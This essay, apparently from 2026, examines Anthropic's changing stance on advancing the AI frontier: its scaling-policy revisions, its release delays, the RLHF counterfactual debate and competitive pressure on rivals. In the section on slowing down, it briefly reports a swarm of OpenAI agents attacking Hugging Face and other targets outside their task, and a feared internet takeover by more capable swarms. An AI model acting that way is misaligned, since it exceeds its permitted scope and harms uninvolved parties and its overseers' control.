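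The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. The public wording was defensible as a best guess, but it hid how close the estimate was to a doubling.

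Anthropic's account changed quickly while it prepared to sell shares. In an amended prospectus in early November, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment, on 10 November, it said it had done so, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In the document describing Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic tentatively concluded that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the two statements can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

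The filing is stronger evidence than a blog post because a company can face legal claims for misleading investors. It is not neutral, though, because the acceleration that triggers a safety threshold is also what Anthropic offers its shareholders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the original October prospectus as Anthropic making "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, the core of its business plan and warning that it would lose to rivals if it failed.

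On 30 November Amodei announced a limit on this use of AI. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and will delay pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. The delay slows development directly, unlike a pause in public releases. The waiting period is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require of every frontier company.

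## What Anthropic said and did about advancing the frontier

Anthropic decided to delay its next model after its position on leading the field had shifted over several years. The evidence for this shift consists of public statements, reports of private conversations and the company's releases. Critics have sometimes treated an impression from a private conversation as a published promise, so it helps to distinguish these sources.

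### The first Claude

In 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic kept the first Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. This is probably the clearest case of restraint in the company's history. Claude might have led a new market, and Anthropic let OpenAI get there first. Giving up that chance is good evidence that its concern about advancing the frontier was sincere, even if a rumour about Claude then hurried ChatGPT's release.

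The policy on capabilities research in Anthropic's March 2023 essay covered only publication, so the company could train the world's strongest model without violating it. But the stated reason was that Anthropic did not want to speed up AI progress, so a reader could fairly conclude that the company did not want to do so by other means either.

A month later, TechCrunch reported on a leaked document that Anthropic had prepared for investors. The company wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years. It planned to spend about $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the strongest AI of the time. It also told investors that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

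The fundraising document is hard to reconcile with a plan to stay permanently behind the frontier, even though it was meant to excite investors and described a model Anthropic hoped to train rather than a release date. A company that expects the leading developers to become impossible to catch has a strong reason to be among them.

### The Claude 3 dispute

Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024 and advertised its largest version, Opus, as better than every other model on the market. Some people who followed the company closely were surprised. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, had understood from Dario Amodei that Anthropic had a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch".

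Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, then described a conversation he had with Amodei in late October 2022. He understood that Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and might build the strongest models for its own safety research. He also understood that it would sell access only to its second-best models, and would wait for a competitor to release something better first. On this account, the promise applied only to launches, so Anthropic could keep it even if it had stronger models internally than its competitors did.

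Gwern thought the first two public versions of Claude fitted such a policy. Claude 2 could read longer texts than other good models but was substantially weaker than GPT-4. But a company that was unable to match GPT-4 would have released the same models, so the releases are weak evidence that a promise existed.

Evan Hubinger, who joined Anthropic in 2023, said that while he was trying to understand the company before joining, he never got the impression that it would refrain from advancing the state of the art. In the comments on *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a forum post defending the launch, he recalled staff saying they wanted to "think carefully about when to do releases" and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety. He took these remarks as general thoughts about strategy. He had heard of a stricter promise only once, from someone outside the company, and called the affair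 "an honest miscommunication coupled to a game of telephone".

That explanation works well for a rumour spreading through a community, but less well for Moskovitz and Gwern, who had both talked to Amodei directly. One critic also said that another Anthropic employee had confidently described the idea as widespread in 2022. Hubinger replied that the critic had misdescribed his colleague's remarks.

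Other participants asked why nobody at Anthropic had corrected the impression. One argued that a company that benefits from a reputation for caution should look for such misunderstandings and clear them up. Participants offered several explanations, and the evidence doesn't show which is right.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners took a tentative plan for a promise | Hubinger heard similar remarks and did not take them as a commitment; nobody has produced Amodei's exact words | Moskovitz and Gwern reported much the same impression |
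| Amodei meant it and later changed his mind | Anthropic held back the first Claude; ChatGPT then transformed the market | Anthropic never announced a change |
| Anthropic knew of a useful misunderstanding and left it alone | It did not clarify its position after the Claude 3 launch | Hubinger had barely heard of the idea before then, so others may not have known either |
| Amodei deliberately gave a false impression | The impression reassured an investor | His releases fitted it for more than a year, and there is no direct evidence of an intent to deceive |

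The word "meaningfully" makes the dispute harder to resolve, since Opus was better than GPT-4 in some ways but wasn't a new generation of model. One participant suggested discounting Anthropic's advertisements, because every company exaggerates. Another answered that outsiders can't hold a company to anything if its own public statements don't count as evidence.

Some commenters thought such a promise was implausible from the start, because hardly any company with hundreds of staff and billions of dollars of investment could keep it. Others replied that Anthropic was founded before the ChatGPT boom, when commercial pressure was much weaker. That reasonably explains why people believed the promise, but it is also a reason to expect that even a sincere plan would not last once that pressure grew.

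Whether the launch did harm is a separate question. In a poll of forum readers, most did not think it had increased the risk from AI, though one critic insisted that the result did not settle whether Anthropic had kept its word. *Anthropic AI made the right call* argued that rivals of similar quality divide the available investment and reduce one another's profits, so a company without OpenAI's monopoly would attract less money. This assumes a roughly fixed pool of money, which is doubtful given the enormous sums raised since then. The post also dismissed the worry that more leading companies would make an agreement to slow down less likely, because it expected no such agreement anyway, but by late 2026 the leading companies were openly discussing one.

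### Samin's collection of statements

In late 2025 the AI safety advocate Mikhail Samin gathered these accounts and added new ones. He wrote that Nishad Singh, another early investor and a former executive of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had formed the same impression as Moskovitz. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had given similar assurances to prospective employees and donors, some of whom now felt betrayed. Singh's account reached the public through Samin, and several of Samin's other sources are anonymous.

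Samin also quoted an early public description of the strategy. The speaker said Anthropic should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art" and should not race ahead, build far bigger models than other organisations or stir up excitement about the latest advances. This is firmer evidence than a remembered conversation, although the speaker made no formal commitment.

He asked Anthropic to say openly whether its policy had changed, and if so, why. He concluded more broadly that staff should treat the company more like an ordinary competitor in the race unless its governance improved. He conceded that other AI companies had behaved much worse over legislation, but thought Anthropic's better conduct came from its need to keep its employees' trust.

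According to his post, some of Anthropic's severance agreements until July 2024 barred departing staff from criticising the company or revealing that they had agreed not to. Anthropic then said it would not enforce these clauses against people raising safety concerns. The lack of complaints from former employees before that is therefore weak evidence that they had none.

### The pledge to pause

Hubinger wrote in March 2024 that Anthropic's strategy had become more definite since its early days. The company would write safety commitments into its Responsible Scaling Policy, then train and release models only as those commitments allowed. Such a policy lets a company lead the field as long as its safeguards are good enough.

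The policy's first version appeared in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was a little softer: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran the company's ability to follow its safety procedures.

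Anthropic removed this pledge on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. It also wrote that the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that the safeguards planned for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described the highest standard of security against theft of a model's weights as "currently not possible".

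Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies mainly on the argument that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company therefore separated the measures it would take whatever its rivals did from a stricter set that it recommended to the whole industry. It promised to follow the stricter set only where it could be confident that other relevant developers were doing the same.

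Anthropic gave up the pledge before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind, acknowledging that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". In return, it accepted new disclosure duties, including a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some circumstances, outside review of that report. These duties can embarrass a company into behaving better, but they do not require it to stop.

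*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the change as a retreat to arguments that Anthropic itself finds reasonable, but credits the company for admitting it, since withdrawing a commitment openly shows more integrity than breaking it silently. Anthropic was less open about an earlier change. Samin found that an early version of the policy included a promise to manage the company's plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. A later version dropped this promise, and Anthropic did not mention the removal in its list of changes.

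Anthropic issued four more versions by 8 July 2026, as many as in the policy's first two and a half years. Frequent revision suits a fast-moving field, but it makes any one version a poor guide to what the company will do a year later.

### The Mythos delay

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, but did not release it to the public, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reported. Under *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Google, Microsoft and Apple, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted them to find and fix software weaknesses before attackers could exploit them with similar models, and set aside up to $100 million in free use of the model.

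On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-level model, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that this came less than three months after Anthropic had considered the earlier Mythos model too disruptive for any existing safeguards. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic called Fable 5 state of the art on nearly all the tests the company had run. When a user asks about certain dangerous subjects, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions and accepted that the safeguard would block some harmless requests.

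Anthropic held back both the first Claude and Mythos, but it waited for different things. In 2022 it waited until other companies' public models had nearly caught up. In 2026 it waited until its own safeguards against cyberattacks were ready, and then launched a model it described as the best available. It had already announced Mythos Preview and published its test results, so rivals knew what was possible even though most customers couldn't use it. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will give up sales to prevent misuse, but not that it is reluctant to lead.

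### The call to slow down

At the end of July 2026, more than 1,000 technology company employees, including Amodei, asked Washington to support a coordinated slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). In his September essay, Amodei gave AI's growing part in building its successors as one reason for slowing down. Another was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

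He proposed embedded outside evaluators, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The other two steps depend on other companies and governments, as does the stricter half of the scaling policy.

Karpf was suspicious because the company was preparing to sell shares and reportedly expected to tell investors that its potential market exceeded $30 trillion. A slowdown that binds every developer would tend to keep them in their current order, with Anthropic near the front. Amodei presented the slowdown as a way for developers to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This does not make the proposal bad, but supporting it is weaker evidence of restraint than accepting a delay that competitors did not share.

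In November, Anthropic accepted a six-week delay in pretraining its next model, which moved the start to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the next generation required better alignment and security than the company then had. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, and he called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to work that included alignment.

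One commenter below StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could know that this was a real pause. The commenter suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be using its chips for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that such a public deception would probably provoke a whistleblower. The doubt is reasonable for the six weeks, since the announcement does not describe how Anthropic used its computing power during them. It applies less to the transfer of staff, which takes people away from capabilities work at any stage of the training cycle. The METR researchers with access to Anthropic's systems are better placed than the public to check both.

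Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads the same essay as an admission that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top on safety, and so draws others into both races. Amodei did not concede that much. Mowshowitz's better point is that if Anthropic's own safety standards are inadequate for superintelligence, getting rivals to match them does little to make up for a faster race.

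### Zarkesh's letter

The fullest account of how the company's thinking changed comes from a former employee, Shaya Zarkesh, in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). He writes that he joined in October 2024 to research reinforcement learning for computer use, and rose to lead an internal research infrastructure team. He left about three months before publishing the letter on 26 November, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off for Anthropic's existence.

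He describes three stages. At first, Anthropic was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then set out a strategy of staying near the frontier without accelerating it. Finally, it came to believe that pushing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, was desirable as well as acceptable.

Zarkesh arrived after the Claude 3 launch, so he can speak from experience only about the last stage. The first stage is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's founding announcement, in which Amodei promised more capable systems, though people inside the company may have been less certain than its publicity. The middle stage has better support, because it matches the treatment of the first Claude, the early public description that Samin quoted, and what Moskovitz and Gwern had understood. Amodei's reply to Nathan Calvin in October 2026, which Mowshowitz reproduced, also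 fits a gradual change. Amodei wrote that a company has more influence at the frontier, which he called "one lesson I've learned repeatedly", although he also said that Anthropic had held its basic theory for many years. Together these accounts suggest that the company's intentions shifted under competition, and they give little support to the idea that its early caution was a pretence.

Zarkesh attributes the shift to the staff's sincerity. If people believe Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, keeping it ahead seems altruistic, and compromising on a safety principle to do so becomes easier. He was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before the company would risk falling behind. His examples are Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause and its reversal over zero data retention, under which it does not store business customers' data.

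A commenter on the pretraining delay offered figures that show how this reasoning works. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone then looks like a bad bet. But the comparison leaves out the effect of an extra competitor on the speed of the race. If staying in gives Anthropic a probability *q* of leading, and the faster race lowers everyone's chance of success by *d* percentage points, the chance of a good outcome is

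*q × 80 + (1 − q) × 60 − d = 60 + 20q − d*

Staying in helps only if *20q* is greater than *d*. With an even chance of leading, staying in is better only if the race lowers the chance of success by less than 10 points. If rivals are almost as safe, with a 75% chance of success, that limit falls to 2.5 points. The case for staying in therefore depends heavily on how much less safe Anthropic thinks its competitors are.

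Zarkesh makes this point without the arithmetic. He argues that Anthropic has an incentive to remain pessimistic about its rivals, especially OpenAI and Sam Altman, because a more charitable view of them would make its own acceleration harder to justify on safety grounds. He thinks individuals feel the same pressure, because people whose identity rests on altruism find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. He did not see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left. However, Anthropic's incentive to distrust its rivals does not show that its distrust is mistaken.

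Zarkesh worries most about how this distrust will affect negotiations over slowing down. OpenAI had recently published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, which he says laboratories usually guard closely. He calls this an olive branch, since OpenAI did not know whether others would do the same. He accepts that a limit based on perplexity might suit OpenAI commercially, and that perplexity is only a rough guide to danger because later training and safeguards also matter. But any mechanism will face reasonable objections, and he fears that Anthropic may be unable to tell its safety objections from its competitive ones.

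Zarkesh also gives the company a great deal of credit in the letter. He believes that its founding premise was sincere and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. He praises Anthropic's precedents on safety and transparency, its published alignment research, its work with politicians and its warnings about risk. He calls the embedded evaluators, the delayed pretraining run and the transfer of researchers to safety meaningful sacrifices. He also thinks Anthropic is now in an extraordinary position to do good and no longer needs a low opinion of its competitors to justify its existence.

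He nevertheless judges its overall effect to be negative. He believes Anthropic significantly accelerated the race by advancing the frontier itself, by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improving AI, and by helping Chinese developers, who trained their models on Claude's answers. He adds that its hostility towards competitors and China has held back cooperation. His job allowed him to observe closely how colleagues justified their decisions, but he offers no measurements of these effects. Neither his testimony nor Anthropic's statements can establish how fast OpenAI, Google or the Chinese companies would have moved if Anthropic had remained as cautious as it was earlier.

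## How much would have happened without Anthropic

Testing Zarkesh's claim that Anthropic sped up the race requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if Anthropic had not existed, or had not done a given piece of work. The difference is the counterfactual effect. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so every estimate depends on assumptions about what rivals would have done.

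### Estimating a counterfactual effect

For a single method, the estimate starts with who else was close to it and how long they would have taken. It also depends on how much the method mattered in the meantime. A rough formula is

*time gained = L × v*

where *L* is the time rivals would have needed and *v* is the fraction by which the method speeds up progress while developers use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method makes progress 5% faster and that rivals would have found it 40 weeks later. The field ends up 2 weeks ahead of where it would have been. After the 40 weeks it stays 2 weeks ahead but gains no more, because developers would have had the method by then anyway.

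A popular product can also attract investors, whose money speeds up work unrelated to the method behind the product. This effect is harder to estimate, and most of the disagreement over RLHF is about it.

Having a method first is different from causing others to use it. Baidu's researchers measured scaling laws more than two years before Anthropic's founders did, but rivals built enormous models after reading the founders' paper and seeing GPT-3. The founders therefore have a strong claim to influence, despite a weak claim to the discovery. By contrast, Anthropic had a chat assistant months before ChatGPT appeared, but OpenAI could build ChatGPT from its own earlier research. When a competitor names a method in its technical report, that is good evidence of influence, but it doesn't show that the competitor would otherwise have gone without something similar.

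Shares of credit can also add up to more than 100%. If neither of two founders would have started a company alone, each one's counterfactual effect is the whole company. GPT-3 may have needed Amodei's insistence, Radford's earlier model and Microsoft's supercomputer, so crediting Amodei with a large effect does not reduce the credit due to the others.

Amodei starts from the premise that a sizable number of organisations can build powerful AI, and concludes that how they build it matters enormously. If the premise is right, removing one company now would not slow AI much. The premise was less true in 2021, when far fewer organisations were trying. By the same reasoning, Anthropic can claim less credit for safety methods that its rivals would have developed themselves.

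A small counterfactual effect is not a complete moral defence. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) says he does not know whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because one can do it more safely than the competition. But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

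### The dispute over RLHF

Paul Christiano led the 2017 work on human feedback at OpenAI, where Amodei was his manager. In a January 2023 forum post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he defended that work against the charge that it had hastened dangerous AI. He wrote that he had never expected simple RLHF to be enough for very advanced systems. He wanted to work on its successors, such as debate, but most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, and a working example could change their minds.

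Christiano argued that RLHF was not very important to companies' profits at the time, because imitation learning, in which a model trains on good example answers, works nearly as well. He expected RLHF to become more valuable, but he thought this made it more certain that somebody would develop it. He expected safety research in general to cause only a small part of capabilities progress, since few people do it and they are not trying to speed up that progress.

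Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, answered that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, by raising OpenAI's valuation and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he credited RLHF with most of that effect. He also thought the method had not been inevitable. He wrote that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, though the gap was almost two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. In that time, he said, no other capabilities laboratory had set up its own RLHF except Anthropic, which he did not count because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

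Christiano thought other things explained ChatGPT's success better. OpenAI had trained it to talk to ordinary users and made it easy to try, and the public had not noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He expected people to notice by GPT-4's release at the latest. He also said that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would obviously have made it or something equally good.

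Habryka did not accept Schulman as independent evidence. Schulman also cared about safety, and Habryka thought he would have avoided RLHF if somebody had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. Habryka asked for examples of RLHF teams at organisations with no connection to Christiano.

That is a fair test, and the best-known work from before ChatGPT fails it. DeepMind used human judgements to train its chatbot Sparrow, but its researchers had co-written the 2017 paper with Christiano. Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's larger team for fine-tuning language models, had also moved to DeepMind. Google's LaMDA was more independent, but according to one participant in the discussion, Google had trained it without RLHF. Habryka therefore has the better case on whether outsiders were developing RLHF itself, and Christiano on whether they could build a chat assistant another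 way.

Another reader tried to use Christiano's argument against him, saying that his work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they would not have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner or differently matters, and that most research has only this kind of effect. His reply is right, and it applies to the harm as well as the benefit, because developing a method early can speed up AI even if someone was certain to develop it eventually.

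### From dollars to weeks

Habryka estimated that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, including what companies such as Google spend internally. Christiano had called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but had not realised how broadly Habryka was defining investment. He said he would probably accept the figure as an increase of 2 to 5% in that total.

He also corrected one of his own objections. He had complained that if every important event received as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. But independent effects combine by their squares. A hundred causes, each moving investment up or down by $10 billion, produce a typical variation of

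*√(100 × 10²) = 100*

or $100 billion. An effect of $10 billion from one very successful product is therefore not absurd.

The two men had come close to agreeing about the money, but they still disagreed about how much time it saved. If the increase lasts a year, the calculation is

*weeks gained = 52 × g × m*

where *g* is the increase as a fraction of total investment. The multiplier *m* is how much more each extra dollar speeds up advanced AI than an average dollar does. Habryka guessed that *m* was 3 to 5, because he expected a good part of the new money to aim directly at artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most tasks.

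| Multiplier | Weeks gained from 2% more investment | Weeks gained from 5% more investment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (progress proportional to investment) | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 13.0 |

Christiano guessed that such a 5% increase in investment would save less than a week if it lasted only one year, and one to two weeks if it lasted longer. His one-year figure is lower than it would be if progress sped up in proportion to investment, because he allowed for diminishing returns. It implies that each 1% of extra investment speeds up progress by less than 0.4%. He put the full delay from not releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks, because he thought the release had also accelerated AI in ways other than investment.

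Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, higher than most in the table because he included a small chance that ChatGPT had made a very large difference to the race. He worried even more that ChatGPT would draw in more competitors, especially Google and Microsoft, which he considered less careful than the leading AI laboratories.

The weeks in the table measure the effect of ChatGPT, and RLHF accounts for only part of that effect. Habryka gave RLHF at least half the credit. If its share was exactly half, the largest figure would fall to 6.5 weeks, and almost none of that would be due to research Anthropic published.

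Anthropic may still have affected when ChatGPT was released. Christiano's estimate compares that release with a world where the public had to wait a few more months for something like GPT-4. That is close to what would have happened if OpenAI had never heard the rumour about Claude and had kept to its March 2023 plan. If the Reuters account of the rumour is right, Anthropic could therefore be partly responsible for an acceleration of one to four weeks, even though it had not released a product or a useful paper. This figure relies on a rough guess and a late recollection, so it indicates only the likely scale of the effect.

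Neither side's estimate is trivial by the industry's standards. Amodei called a six-week delay to pretraining very substantial. Christiano's estimate of 1 to 4 weeks is shorter, and Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks is longer.

### The assumptions that matter most

The answer depends heavily on the total invested in AI. One participant calculated that $50 billion a year would pay for about 55,000 people at a single company, at $300,000 each in salary and twice that in equipment. That seemed too many for companies with 100,000 to 200,000 employees. He thought the major companies had probably invested about $50 billion between them. If so, ChatGPT's $10 billion was a 20% increase, which gives about 10 weeks with no multiplier. Applying Habryka's multiplier to the smaller total would largely double-count, because that total already leaves out a lot of money that was never going to advance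 the frontier.

How long the effect lasted matters as much. If GPT-4 would have brought in the same money four months later, the extra investment lasted for a third of a year, and every figure in the table falls by two-thirds, with the proportional estimate becoming two to six days. But early investment can pay for products that attract more investment, in which case a one-year calculation is too low.

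Later events support both possibilities. Google's late decision to build one giant model, prompted by ChatGPT, favours a multiplier above 1, since the money went directly to frontier models. Spending has since grown far beyond anything in the 2023 exchange. ChatGPT may have started a self-sustaining race, or models may have been becoming so valuable that investors would have arrived within months whatever OpenAI did in November 2022. Christiano had suggested asking how many dollars were spent earlier than they otherwise would have been, and how much earlier. This is a better measure than a single sum, but nobody has calculated it.

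Microsoft's Bing chatbot, often called Sydney, was an early test of the claim that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF. In February 2023 it behaved so erratically that it alarmed the public. Relying on Gwern Branwen's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, Habryka concluded that imitation produced an "economically unviable" product. Others in the discussion thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. It repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. It also searched the web, so users could plant pages for it to find. Sydney is weak evidence about RLHF in general, but it supports one participant's narrower point that RLHF may improve good answers only a little while doing much more to prevent terrible ones, which may matter most to a large company deciding whether to release a chatbot.

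Two of OpenAI's models provide a cleaner comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model outputs that people had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano cited head-to-head comparisons in which the difference was real but modest. Another participant tried text-davinci-002 in conversation several times and found ChatGPT far better. OpenAI may also have changed the training data, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF. And because text-davinci-002 learned from human ratings too, its good results don't show how well a developer could have done without them.

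Anthropic's 2021 comparison of rankings with imitation supports a middle position, because rankings helped most where quality varies by degree, as it does in conversation. Some later chat models worked without preference training, but by then developers could copy the answers of assistants that already had RLHF, so they are poor evidence of what imitation would have achieved in 2022. RLHF probably made a good chatbot possible somewhat sooner and safer to release, but the public's surprise depended more on the underlying model and the free interface.

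Christiano also doubted that a few weeks of acceleration did much harm. Like other defenders of early scaling, he thought time was most valuable once AI systems were close to being dangerous, and he saw little work in 2018 that would reduce the risk. If an event makes every later development happen two weeks sooner, it shortens the earlier, less productive period by two weeks but doesn't shorten the final period. The final period does get shorter if the event also speeds up progress during it, as additional well-funded competitors could.

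His recent views make that exception more important. In the introduction to an interview, *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. Christiano wants laboratories to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. By his own reasoning, a week matters much more now than it did in 2018. He recently joined OpenAI's board, though he was speaking as a private citizen.

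### Pressure on OpenAI and Google

Anthropic directly affects the pace of AI when it builds a model before anyone else can. The length of its lead roughly limits this effect. If Anthropic had disappeared just before releasing its best model, the public frontier would have reached the same level when the next company caught up. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month's lead. Amodei described a lead of several months before the Mythos delay. The direct effect was therefore probably between a few weeks and a few months in 2026, and smaller in years when Anthropic was behind.

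A short lead makes Anthropic less responsible for how fast frontier AI advances, but it also leaves less time for safety. According to CA23, Anthropic's real strategy is to race to build the most capable AI it can control, then use its lead to do alignment research before going further. A lead of less than a month would leave little time for that research.

Anthropic's lead over its rivals also doesn't account for competitive pressure, since rivals may be close behind only because they have been responding to Anthropic. The launch of Claude 3 in March 2024 led to a careful debate about this. *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative*, a forum post from that year, discusses two specific harms rather than using the vague phrase "race dynamics". A rival might test its models less before release, or move people and computing power from alignment to capabilities.

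The post considers what would happen if OpenAI released its next model three months early. The time would have to come from pretraining, later training, safety testing or product development. OpenAI would need a model better than Claude 3, so it could not easily cut training and would have to shorten safety testing and product development instead. The writer doubted that OpenAI would hurry, because it had apparently released GPT-4 on 14 March to mark Pi Day. Google had also published results for Gemini Ultra before Claude 3 appeared, so Anthropic was responsible only for whatever Claude 3 added to the pressure from Google.

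Readers were less confident. One said that if people thought Claude was better than ChatGPT, Sam Altman would not let that last long. Another pointed out that how much testing a model needs is partly a matter of judgement, so pressure could reduce testing without anyone breaking a rule. Microsoft and other companies might also spend more if the market looked crowded.

Commenters disagreed about how far Claude 3 had moved the frontier. One commenter on *Anthropic announces new SOTA Claude 3* called the claims advertising and said that slightly better scores a year after GPT-4 were hardly a major accelerant. Another replied that perception often matters more. In a discussion of *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Claude 3's successor, a commenter reported asking Anthropic and being told that the company believed Claude 3 was noticeably beyond the state of the art at release.

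OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, 17 months after Claude 3, so the Claude 3 launch did not lead to the rushed new generation of models that some people had feared. But in May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. The 2024 post had said that reassigning that team's people or chips would be a serious concern. There is no evidence that Claude 3 caused the breakup, and disagreements inside OpenAI are a more likely explanation. Still, two months after the launch, conditions at OpenAI were worse than assumed in the argument for releasing Claude 3.

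Even a company with no interest in catastrophic risk has reasons to delay a release, such as bugs and security flaws. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, part of a longer forum essay, argues that another serious competitor makes a company more willing to release despite those flaws. It concludes that Anthropic brings powerful AI forward "at least a little", though not by much, because other companies would be racing one another anyway. It gives much more weight to Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI and to Anthropic's founding.

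The same essay expresses more concern that Anthropic makes the race worse than that it shortens it. A company that talks publicly about gaining a durable advantage from AI that improves itself could persuade other companies and governments that they need such AI too. Zarkesh says something like this has happened at OpenAI and Google. He has talked to many people at other laboratories since leaving, so he is better informed than an ordinary outsider, but he names no decision at either company that Anthropic caused.

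The rumour about Claude is still the most specific evidence that Anthropic put pressure on OpenAI. There is less evidence that it put pressure on Google, whose best-documented alarm was over ChatGPT. Anthropic's rivals also put pressure on it, as with its move into reasoning models. When three companies push one another, removing any one of them slows the race by less than a third, because the other two still compete with each other.

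Competition has spread some safety practices as well. CA23 rejects Anthropic's strategy overall but accepts that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. The 2024 post doubted that OpenAI would have written its own version of a scaling policy without Anthropic, though it noted that the evaluators now called METR had started the idea. Anthropic therefore deserves less credit for safety policies, just as it deserves less blame for RLHF because others were close to developing it.

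### Safety-minded researchers in frontier work

Christiano thought the best argument that safety researchers had done harm was that they had helped train language models. He considered RLHF, which his critics had focused on, less important. His view fits what happened at OpenAI, where Amodei's group influenced the scale of GPT-3 more than it influenced whether a chatbot used RLHF.

He also guessed that he was among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI between 2017 and 2020, though not among the top 10, and that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures agree, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. If ten people each had the same effect and their contributions added up, they would have brought it forward by about six weeks. A small group of talented researchers can therefore accelerate AI as much as ChatGPT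 did by most of the estimates above, if nobody equally good would have taken their places.

The hardest part to estimate is what the people Anthropic didn't hire would do instead. Suppose Anthropic hires a researcher from a university safety group, and its next choice would have been 10% less productive. Anthropic gains a tenth of a researcher's work, while the university group loses all of it. The rejected candidate may then join another frontier company. In that case, the hire has added almost one researcher to frontier work as a whole if companies are short of able people, but very little if they are short of money or chips. Either way, the loss to independent safety research may be larger than the gain to Anthropic's capabilities.

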